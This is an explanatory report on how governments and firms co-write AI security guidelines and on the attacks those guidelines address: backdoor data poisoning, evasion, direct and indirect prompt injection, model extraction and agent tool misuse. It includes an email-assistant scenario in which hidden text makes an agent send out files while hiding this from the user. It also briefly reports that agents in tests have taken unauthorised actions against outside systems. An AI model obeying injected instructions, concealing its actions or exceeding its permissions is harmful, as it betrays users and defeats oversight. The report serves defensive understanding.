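# Security Guidelines for AI Systems Written Jointly by Governments and Companies

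## What these guidelines are and how they are written

On 17 June 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published voluntary guidance on the security of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with limited human direction. The guidance, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), is for system owners, the organisations responsible for an AI system in use, whether or not they built the model inside it. A bank that buys a model and uses it to sign up new clients is a system owner, and automated client onboarding is one of the examples CSA works through, along with coding assistants and fraud detection. CSA developed the text with industry, other parts of government and partners abroad, and took public comments on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025.

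The United Kingdom and the United States have issued comparable documents, which firms also helped to draft, test or revise. This process, sometimes called co-creation, gives firms a larger role than simply telling them about a finished text.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidelines, distinguishes three areas in its draft Cyber AI Profile: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. A bank does the first when it protects its AI fraud detector from tampering, the second when it uses an AI tool to spot intruders on its network, and the third when it trains staff to recognise fraudulent emails written by AI. Singapore's guidance and the UK's code deal with securing AI systems. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the consultation that the UK's Department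 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened in 2024, covers risks to AI and leaves aside the cyber security risks that stem from it. These risks can overlap, since an attacker who takes over a badly protected AI system can use it to attack others.

### Guideline, code, standard and law

A guideline recommends security measures that nobody is legally required to adopt. In a code of practice, a government sets out principles and more detailed provisions. The code is also voluntary unless a law makes it binding, although its wording can suggest otherwise. Many provisions in DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) use "shall", which DSIT defines as marking "a requirement for the voluntary Code". A firm must meet these provisions only if it wants to claim that it follows the code. "Should" marks only a recommendation.

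A standard is a document of checkable requirements that a standards body has approved. A buyer can write it into a contract, and an auditor can test a supplier against it. A law binds everyone in its scope, whether or not they agreed to it.

One text can pass through several of these forms. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for secure AI development. DSIT worked them into a draft code in May 2024 and a final code in January 2025, then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body with members from across the communications and computing industry. ETSI published a technical specification and later adopted a European standard. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a DSIT official's account of the process, describes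 the outcome as "clear, testable requirements" in place of principles. DSIT plans to revise its code to mirror the standard.

Whether voluntary guidelines become law is a political choice. DSIT considered regulation in 2024 but postponed it, reasoning that it first needed fuller evidence and international agreement. A voluntary 2018 UK code for internet-connected consumer products had already led to enforceable requirements in an Act of Parliament. Standards can also gain legal weight without becoming laws. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, the European Union can request a standard to support its legislation, and the standard becomes "harmonised" once the European Commission cites it in the Union's Official Journal. ETSI adopted the AI security standard through a different procedure, for proposals from its own members.

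### How firms take part

Answering a consultation is the way of contributing that takes a firm the least effort and gives it the least control. Officials write the draft, publish it with questions, read the answers and decide alone what to change. DSIT's call for views ran for twelve weeks and had 28 questions. Respondents could support or reject each of the twelve draft principles, propose new wording, and report what compliance would cost them. Of the respondents, 80% endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The final code added a thirteenth principle, on the disposal of data and models. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages cannot be taken to represent industry as a whole.

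Firms often respond to consultations through a trade association. AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), from the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, reached CSA's chief executive one day before the deadline. Agencies sometimes ask for comments before they have a draft, as in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). More often, they ask for comments on a draft. NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)", which is found in US federal documents of late 2026, where most other documents use "AI".

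Working groups bring firms in earlier. For its Cyber AI Profile, NIST set up a "community of interest" that more than 6,500 people had joined by December 2025. NIST shared a concept paper with them in February 2025, held a workshop in April and a series of meetings in the summer, and released a preliminary draft in December. According to *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), responses to the concept paper confirmed that guidelines were needed and that NIST's existing cybersecurity framework was the right starting point. The workshop then identified critical topics, and the summer meetings refined the priorities. Participants influenced the profile's direction more than its wording. NIST's own experts led the drafting, and NIST decides what the profile will contain. A workshop can also influence which document comes next.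 More than 400 people attended one on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's incident response guidelines among the resulting tasks.

Governments sometimes commission someone in industry to write guidance. Respondents to the UK consultation had asked for help in applying the code, and DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies each provision to scenarios such as a customer chatbot and a fraud detector, with examples of how to meet it. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed every version, so the government kept the final say. The guide also brings in Sotiropoulos's earlier work. It refers readers to a well-known list of security risks in language model applications, which he co-leads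 at OWASP, a community of software security practitioners. OWASP (2025) presented its own guidelines as "a supporting foundation" for the government's.

Firms can also lend engineers and test systems. NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us* describes the procedure. NIST announces a project and its technical requirements in the US government's official gazette, and interested firms reply with a letter naming the products and expertise they offer. NIST considers the letters in order of arrival and accepts those that fit. The chosen firms sign a research agreement and supply hardware, software or staff, and some send guest researchers to work at the centre. Together they build a working demonstration, which becomes the basis for the published implementation guide. The firms strongly influence what the guide shows to be feasible, but NIST picks the project and the participants.

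Firms share in the decision itself only in a standards body. At ETSI, at least four members must support a proposal before work can begin, and committees of members' representatives write the text. The committee can approve a technical specification on its own, but the whole membership votes on an ETSI Standard. For a European standard, the kind that now covers AI security, national standards organisations such as the British Standards Institution consult at home and then vote. Under ETSI's working procedures, they have 60 days to collect comments and vote. Certain stakeholder organisations may comment in the same period but cannot vote. Votes are weighted by country, and a draft needs at least 71% of the weighted votes cast to pass. A firm that wants to affect this last stage has to persuade its national body. Governments take part in ETSI too, and DSIT has led the writing of several of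 ETSI's documents on AI security.

### What each side brings

Officials who want to know what happens in live AI systems mostly have to ask the firms that run them. These firms know which data and tools their systems can reach, and they are normally the first to notice an attack. Published research gives officials only part of this information. Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 sources on AI cyber security for DSIT, and industry had produced only 28% of them.

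Governments have threat intelligence, which is knowledge of attackers and their methods, gathered across many victims and partly from secret sources. They can also bring competitors together, and they have no product to sell. NIST tries to protect this neutrality. Companies that join its AI research consortium contribute expertise, products, data or models. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may describe their membership publicly only in set wording, which includes a statement that NIST endorses no product.

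One weakness of writing guidelines jointly is that firms have reason to favour measures they already take and to resist those that would expose them. DSIT considered a form on which AI developers would tell customers how they had secured their products, but dropped the idea after discussions with stakeholders. It cited the burden on firms, possible legal liability, and doubt that the form would improve practice more than a code would. These may have been good reasons, but the form would have given buyers information they otherwise lack, and that lack is a large part of the case for having a baseline.

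### The economic case for a shared baseline

Baseline security is the minimum set of protections that every organisation in a group is expected to have. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore in *Science*, explains why the market does not provide it, using the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell which is which. A buyer who picks at random should pay $1,500 on average. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, so only bad cars remain on offer and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot verify a vendor's claims about security and will not pay extra for it, so the vendor has little reason to spend money on it.

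Buyers of AI seem to be in an even worse position, because many do not know what to ask for. DSIT commissioned a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 39% did not expect any specific security features in AI companies' products, and another 33% were unsure. Nearly half (47%) had no AI-specific security practices of their own. A published baseline gives such buyers a list of questions to ask suppliers.

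The other market failure concerns harm to third parties. Someone might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, yet pay nothing to stop it from using their computer to attack a stranger's website. How much this matters depends on how the efforts of different people combine, which the economist Hal Varian modelled. Suppose each participant *i* gains *v*ᵢ if a shared system holds, pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort *x*ᵢ, and chooses the effort that maximises

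*v*ᵢ · P − *c*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ

where P is the probability that the system holds. If P depends on the sum of all efforts, the participant with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* finds further effort worthwhile after everyone else has stopped. That participant does all the work and the others free-ride. If P depends on the smallest effort, as when each family in a besieged city guards its own stretch of wall, effort above the minimum is wasted and the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for all. Adding participants makes the system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

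An AI system built from a purchased model, public training data and third-party software libraries is much like the city wall, since an attacker needs only one weak supplier. A baseline does the most good here, but only if the weakest suppliers adopt it, and voluntary guidance cannot make them. Anderson and Moore note that a protection whose benefit depends on others adopting it may never spread, because everyone waits for someone else to go first. Two secure communication protocols, SSH and IPsec, spread anyway because each was useful to a firm inside its own network from the first day. This suggests that a voluntary guideline will spread more easily where its measures protect the firm that pays for them than where they mainly protect others.

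### Three questions to ask of each case

The UK code does not always state plainly what it requires. Some provisions call for something to happen "regularly", which Sotiropoulos interprets in the accompanying guide as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. Two firms can therefore follow the same provision and do very different amounts of work.

Uptake is the share of eligible organisations that follow a guideline or hold its certificate. There is no list of the organisations that follow a voluntary code, so counting them requires a survey or a certification scheme. DSIT said in 2024 that it intended to monitor the uptake and effectiveness of its code.

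Whether following a guideline reduces harm is the hardest question to answer, because organisations that adopt it may have differed from the rest beforehand. If careful firms sign up first, this selection effect could make a useless scheme look effective. It can also make a scheme look worse than it is. Anderson and Moore report a study by Benjamin Edelman of certificates meant to show that websites are trustworthy. About 3% of all sites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor, because dishonest operators had more reason to buy certificates. To separate a scheme's effect from existing differences between organisations, an evaluator needs attack figures from before and after adoption, or a comparison with similar organisations that did not join.

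## The attacks the guidelines address

An attacker can interfere with an AI system at any stage, from the collection of its training data to the moment an AI agent sends an email or makes a payment. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft by Hamin and colleagues (November 2026), classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning they target, the stage of the life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the previous edition, which has the same title, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish four goals: making a system unusable, making it give wrong results, learning something private from it, and using it for purposes its owner forbids.

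According to NIST, the new draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. Its five authors work at NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the AI voice company ElevenLabs, so industry helped write this document too.

Security teams use two other catalogues. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which groups attackers' techniques by the stage of an attack at which they are useful and includes case studies and countermeasures. An investigator can use it to work out what an intruder probably did next. OWASP's shorter list ranks ten risks for language model applications so that developers know where to start. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), refers to ATLAS and a second OWASP resource, the AI Exchange.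 An attack's inclusion in any of these catalogues is evidence that it is possible, but not that it is common.

### Data poisoning

A model learns from examples, so someone who can alter the examples can alter what it learns. Crude poisoning of the examples makes a model worse in general, which its developer will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to include it in their tests.

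The attacker needs a way to get text into the training data. Developers of large language models collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Developers also buy examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

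Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's data is an impractical amount of text for an attacker to supply, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a passage from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then random text, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total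 of 72 models.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker therefore did not need more documents for a larger model, while a larger training set offers more places to plant them. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

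The experiment was not a complete attack. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, and a model that produces gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. They did not test whether a backdoor from the main training phase survives the safety training that commercial models later receive. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

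The usual security controls against data poisoning are to record where data came from, limit who can change it, filter it before training and test the finished model for odd behaviour. Filtering is difficult when only a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions are poisoned, and a system owner who buys a finished model usually cannot inspect its training data.

Owners have more control over the data a model looks up while running than over its training data. A customer chatbot may answer questions from a folder of product manuals, and anyone who can edit the manuals can change its answers without touching the model. ETSI's definition of data poisoning covers only training data, but tampering with the manuals has much the same effect. This tampering is easier to prevent and undo, because the owner can restrict who edits the folder and restore an earlier version.

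### Tampered models and software from suppliers

Most system owners get some of their models and software libraries from others. A supplier's model may contain a backdoor of the kind just described. Its file may also contain ordinary malware, because some common model formats can hold code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can plant either one with a supplier's password, or with just an account on a public repository and a plausible name for the upload.

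In December 2022, an attacker needed only the name of a software component to attack users of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. The test version of PyTorch depended on this component, which PyTorch's maintainers kept in their own repository. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to the main public repository for Python software, and the standard installation tool used the public copy instead. For five days, people who installed the test version on Linux computers received the attacker's package, which collected files and login keys and sent them out.

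Owners can lower this risk by downloading only from known sources and by checking a file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They can also choose file formats that cannot hold program code and open new models on an isolated computer first. An inventory of components lets them quickly check whether a newly discovered problem affects them. These steps do not reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the supplier published it. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the supplier released, so the owner still has to trust the supplier's training data.

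### Evasion by altered inputs

In an evasion attack the model stays as it is and the attacker changes what goes into it. Take a classifier *f*, which assigns each input *x* to a category. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with the size of *δ* at most *ε*

where *ε* is small enough that a person would not notice the change or would think nothing of it. Such changes often exist because a model can be very sensitive to features that people ignore. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which change will have the most effect. An attacker without one can send many slightly different inputs and watch the answers, or build a substitute model and hope that what fools the substitute also fools the target.

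Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their image classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. They had full knowledge of the classifier and tested it without the maps and other sensors that a self-driving car also uses. A fraudster attacking a bank's fraud detector knows less about the system but can vary the size and timing of small payments until the bank stops blocking them.

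Vassilev and colleagues discuss three main defences. A developer can train the model on altered inputs, which tends to make it less accurate on normal ones. The developer can also have the model classify many randomly disturbed copies of an input and take the most common answer, which requires many times more computation. The third defence is to prove mathematically that no change smaller than *ε* will alter the result, which is hard to do for large models. Any guarantee covers only changes up to *ε*, and a real attacker can make a larger change or one of a different kind. Owners can make it harder for attackers to experiment by limiting the number of queries and hiding the model's exact scores. A bank can also have a person review large or unusual payments, whatever the detector's result.

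### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it into a web page, email or document that the system will read while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. An applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, without technical skill or access to the recruiter's system.

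The article's title makes a comparison with an older attack on databases. A website that looks up a customer's name builds a command in the database language SQL and inserts whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor typed a piece of SQL, the database may execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text only as something to look up.

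Language models offer no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the CV all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around outside text and train models to give it less weight. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out, because the model's response to the markers is also a prediction. Blocking known attack phrases helps even less, since attackers can reword their instructions endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a full remedy like the one for SQL injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

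#### How often the attacks work

Indirect attacks have succeeded more often than direct ones in tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models, in which direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, which had few failures against direct attacks and more against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

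A later competition dealt only with indirect attacks on agents. The security company Gray Swan designed it with the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each of 41 scenarios, participants could write into one outside source, such as an email, a code file or a web page. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

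Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count. Attackers kept finding successful attacks against every model at a steady rate. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Because the attackers could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks like these. Real attackers usually know less, although they may have more time.

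Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and newer models do much better on it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and attackers given 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt success rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

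Repetition matters because an agent may read thousands of outside messages. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time, so the formula gives a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The measured figure was 4.8%, so treating attempts as independent slightly overstates the risk but is a reasonable approximation. At a rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after about 700 attempts.

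Fixed collections of attacks also tend to make new models look safer than they are, since real attackers adapt. Gray Swan ran a harder test by training an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and giving it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios and in 57% of all attempts. When Anthropic added a filter that inspects incoming content for hidden instructions, the share of successful attempts fell to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, which a criminal could rarely do. Even so, the gap between 1% and 57% for the same model shows how much a reported success rate depends on the attacker.

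The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 rested on a test of browser agents in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a newer set of 110 browser scenarios in Anthropic's September card, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven with the safeguards off. None succeeded with its strongest safeguards on, including a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. In the coding test, however, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, even with the filter for incoming content on. Browser agents with several safeguards now seem hard to attack with known methods, which is considerable progress but does not yet extend to every kind of agent.

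### Extraction of data or of the model

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, and a user may be able to extract it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found an odd request that made ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style and reproduce memorised passages. They recovered more than 10,000 of them for about $200 in fees. In another attack, model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs without recovering the original text.

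Attackers may also want to copy the model itself, since a competitor with a copy avoids the cost of training. An attacker can send a model many questions and train a new one on the answers. In some cases, an attacker can also calculate part of the original. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes recovering one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the interface open to every customer. An attacker can also practice evasion attacks on a copy without anyone noticing.

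Developers can remove personal details and repeated passages before training, since models memorise repeated text more readily. They can also add carefully measured random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. They can make a model harder to copy by limiting the number of queries and returning less detail with each answer, but someone who spreads the queries over many accounts and several months is still hard to distinguish from a group of ordinary customers.

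Most system owners are more likely to face a simpler leak, in which a model with access to company files shows an employee a document they aren't allowed to see. Telling the model to keep secrets is weak protection, because a direct prompt injection can override the instruction. It is safer for the software around the model to check the employee's access rights first and withhold forbidden files from the model.

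### Misuse of an agent's tools and permissions

A successful prompt injection makes a chatbot produce a bad answer, but it can make an agent delete files or pay invoices, so the damage depends on what the agent's owner has allowed it to do. To cause this damage, an attacker must influence the agent, usually through prompt injection, and the agent must have more access than its task requires. OWASP's list calls this excess "excessive agency" and divides it into unneeded tools, overly broad permissions, and actions that no person checks.

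Six cyber security agencies from Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States address this risk in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent or could simply be dropped. Many firms will find this advice too strict, because much of the commercial appeal of agents is in work that involves sensitive data.

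Agents can misuse their permissions even without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. During tests, agents have entered the systems of outside organisations in this way. Limiting agents' access helps whether or not there is an attacker, because the limits apply regardless of why an agent went wrong.

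#### An email assistant

Suppose an employee has an AI assistant that can read messages from outside the company, search the employee's private files and send mail. An attacker sends the employee a message containing hidden text, which tells the assistant to find certain documents and send them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the attacker's message, and the model processes the hidden text in the same sequence of tokens as the employee's request. If the attack works, the assistant finds and sends the documents, then gives the employee a normal summary. The attacker can send the same message to a thousand companies with almost no extra effort.

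The attack uses all three permissions, but taking away any one of them does not have the same effect.

| Permission removed | Can hidden instructions still arrive? | Can private data still leave? | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside messages | Not by email, but possibly in a shared file | Yes, if they arrive another way | Most of the assistant's usefulness |
| Searching private files | Yes | Yes, from the mailbox | Answers that draw on files |
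| Sending mail | Yes | No, if there is no other way out | Automatic replies |

Removing the permission to send mail therefore stops the data from leaving by email, but the owner also has to make sure that the assistant can't send it out another way. An assistant that can open web addresses could put the data into an address on the attacker's server, and one that can create calendar invitations could put it in the text of an invitation. Pictures in the assistant's replies can also leak the data if the mail program automatically loads them from an address that the model has written.

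The hidden text can do harm even if no data leaves the mailbox. In one of the competition scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a fake marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the employee misses the deadline. Removing the assistant's permission to change messages would stop it from marking the message as read, but the summary could still leave it out.

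A company that does not want to give up automatic sending altogether can let the assistant write only to colleagues, or have it prepare drafts for the employee to send. With drafts, the mail program must show the employee the actual recipient and attachments. A description written by the assistant is no safeguard, because the competition produced thousands of attacks in which the agent took the harmful action and its reply did not reveal it.

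David C recommends a more flexible rule from an online discussion between two software developers. When a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to the company isn't allowed to search its files or send mail in an employee's name, so the assistant should be unable to do either while handling the stranger's message. It can regain both permissions for a separate task that involves no outside text. Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because if the model sets its own permissions, the text it reads can persuade it to change them.

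### Why ordinary controls still matter

Many of the email assistant's protections are decades-old security practices. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise observe that incidents with agents show the importance of traditional cyber security, but also raise some new problems. Access limits are the most useful of these older controls because they cap the damage from attacks nobody has foreseen. They would also have helped the victims of the PyTorch attack, since malicious software can steal only the keys it can reach.

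Logging helps because attackers rarely succeed on the first attempt. In the competition, they needed about 31 attempts for each success. David C advises owners to record the model's full input, output and tool use, and to investigate failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker still refining the method. However, an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on a private copy, so the victim's logs will contain only the final attempt. Full logs also contain a lot of private information and need protection themselves.

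Patching applies to the model as well as the software around it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on newer models, and 16% of them worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. New products can also still use old models. Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every time the stronger automated attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1, it did so through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

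No single update will protect an AI system against every attack. In June 2026, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. For a system owner, this means retesting after every model change, since a new version may resist the old attacks but fail against different ones.

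## Singapore's guidelines and its addendum on AI agents

CSA separates its general principles from its practical advice because attacks on AI systems and the defences against them keep changing. In October 2024 it published the principles as the *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* and the advice as a longer *Companion Guide*. *Securing Agentic AI* (June 2026) is an addendum to both, and CSA expects system owners to read all three together. None of them is binding. The *Guidelines* only "strongly encourage" owners to consider the principles when they decide how to adopt AI (CSA, 2024).

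### The Guidelines and the Companion Guide

The Guidelines' two principles are that owners should start with a risk assessment and that they should protect a system throughout its life, since hardening the model alone leaves an attacker other ways in. CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) divides that life into five stages. In planning and design, the owner makes staff aware of the threats and assesses the risks. During development, the owner addresses the security of suppliers and protects assets such as the model and its data. For deployment, the owner secures the infrastructure, prepares for incidents and has testers attack the system. Once the system is running, the owner watches for anomalies and gives outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. When the system is retired, the owner securely disposes of the data and model files.

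Little of this was new, because CSA drew on the 2023 guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, NIST's risk management framework, MITRE's ATLAS and an OWASP list of risks in machine learning. Firms that work in several countries can therefore reuse most of their work. But when the Singaporean, British and American documents recommend the same measure, those are not three independent judgements that it works.

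CSA says it keeps the Companion Guide as a separate document, written with AI and cyber security practitioners, because controls for AI are still evolving. CSA's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) describes the guide as a "community-driven resource" that collects measures from industry and academia and prescribes none of them. An agency can tell every system owner to assess the risks without knowing anything about the owner's system. It is much harder for the agency to say with authority which filter best catches hidden instructions, because the answer may be different in six months. Treating the measures as a community resource lets CSA share a promising one without vouching for it.

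The drawback is that the Companion Guide gives owners a list of controls to choose from but sets no minimum. Two firms can both say they used it and have no controls in common, so the guide does not by itself create baseline security. The division of labour between the two documents is also less clear than their labels suggest, because CSA publishes and maintains both and takes suggestions for either at the same email address.

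CSA consulted the public on the 2024 documents from 31 July to 15 September and received 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cyber security firms and professional associations. Its description of the respondents does not mention organisations that only use AI, such as hospitals and retailers, although CSA wrote the Guidelines for all system owners. CSA published the final texts only a month after the consultation closed, and says the responses made the advice clearer and brought it closer to international standards.

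### What firms contributed to the addendum

CSA had already worked on the draft addendum with firms when it opened the public consultation (CSA, 2025). The consultation lasted ten weeks, and CSA published the final text five and a half months after it ended. The main structure stayed the same, as CSA describes both versions in almost the same way, with the same two parts (assessing risks and choosing controls) and the same three use cases.

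The changes that can be traced to firms are to details. AmChamSG welcomed the worked scenarios and the focus on agents, but wanted more guidance on taint tracing, a way of following untrusted data through a system. The final text adds a passage on it, though others may have made the same request. Consultations most easily produce this kind of change, in which users of a document point to a part they cannot apply and the agency explains it better.

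Several of the draft's controls, including taint tracing and the continuous monitoring of agents, depend on telemetry, the records that computers and software send about their own activity. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) argued that these controls are much easier to implement when an organisation combines all its telemetry in one "unified, AI-ready security data layer", and asked CSA to recognise such layers explicitly and encourage owners to consider them. The technical argument is reasonable, since an investigator who has to search separate logs may miss an attack that spans them. CrowdStrike also sells products of this type, and a recommendation from a national agency would have helped its sales. The final addendum lists CrowdStrike as a contributor but does not appear to endorse such layers.

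The addendum also names the consultancy PwC and two companies that test AI, Resaro and Vulcan. When CSA announced the final text, it thanked its partners only as a group and did not explain what had changed or why it had rejected suggestions. Outsiders can compare the draft with the final text and read the responses that firms chose to publish, but they cannot see what firms told CSA while it was writing the draft, when firms probably had the most influence.

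### How the addendum works

The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the addendum covers only cyber security threats to AI agents. CSA left out wider questions of AI safety, fairness and transparency, as well as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks and scams.

An owner first describes the system. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* explains that CSA breaks an agent down into a language model, its instructions, its tools, its memory, and the protocols through which it communicates with other software. The owner then sets out how these parts and any further agents fit together, what each may do, and how far the system acts alone. Finally, the owner describes the system's capabilities in three classes. Cognitive capabilities include planning and reasoning, interaction capabilities cover dealings with people and other systems, and operational capabilities include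 running code and changing files.

CSA groups the risks by origin. Agents run on ordinary software, so they are open to ordinary attacks such as SQL injection. They also have the language model's weaknesses, including prompt injection and data leaks. Their autonomy and tools add two risks, which CSA calls rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. In a rogue action, an agent does something harmful that its owner did not intend, because its instructions were malicious or ambiguous. Disclosure can happen through a series of steps that each look legitimate, so it is hard to block with a rule about any single step.

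The owner then assesses and treats the risks in this order:

1. Decide how autonomous the system is, map its workflow, and find the points where an attacker could act.
2. Identify what harm the agent's capabilities would allow at each of those points, and rank the risks by likelihood and impact, taking into account the owner's resources and appetite for risk.
3. Choose controls for each stage of the system's life.
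4. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat the exercise periodically and after any significant change.

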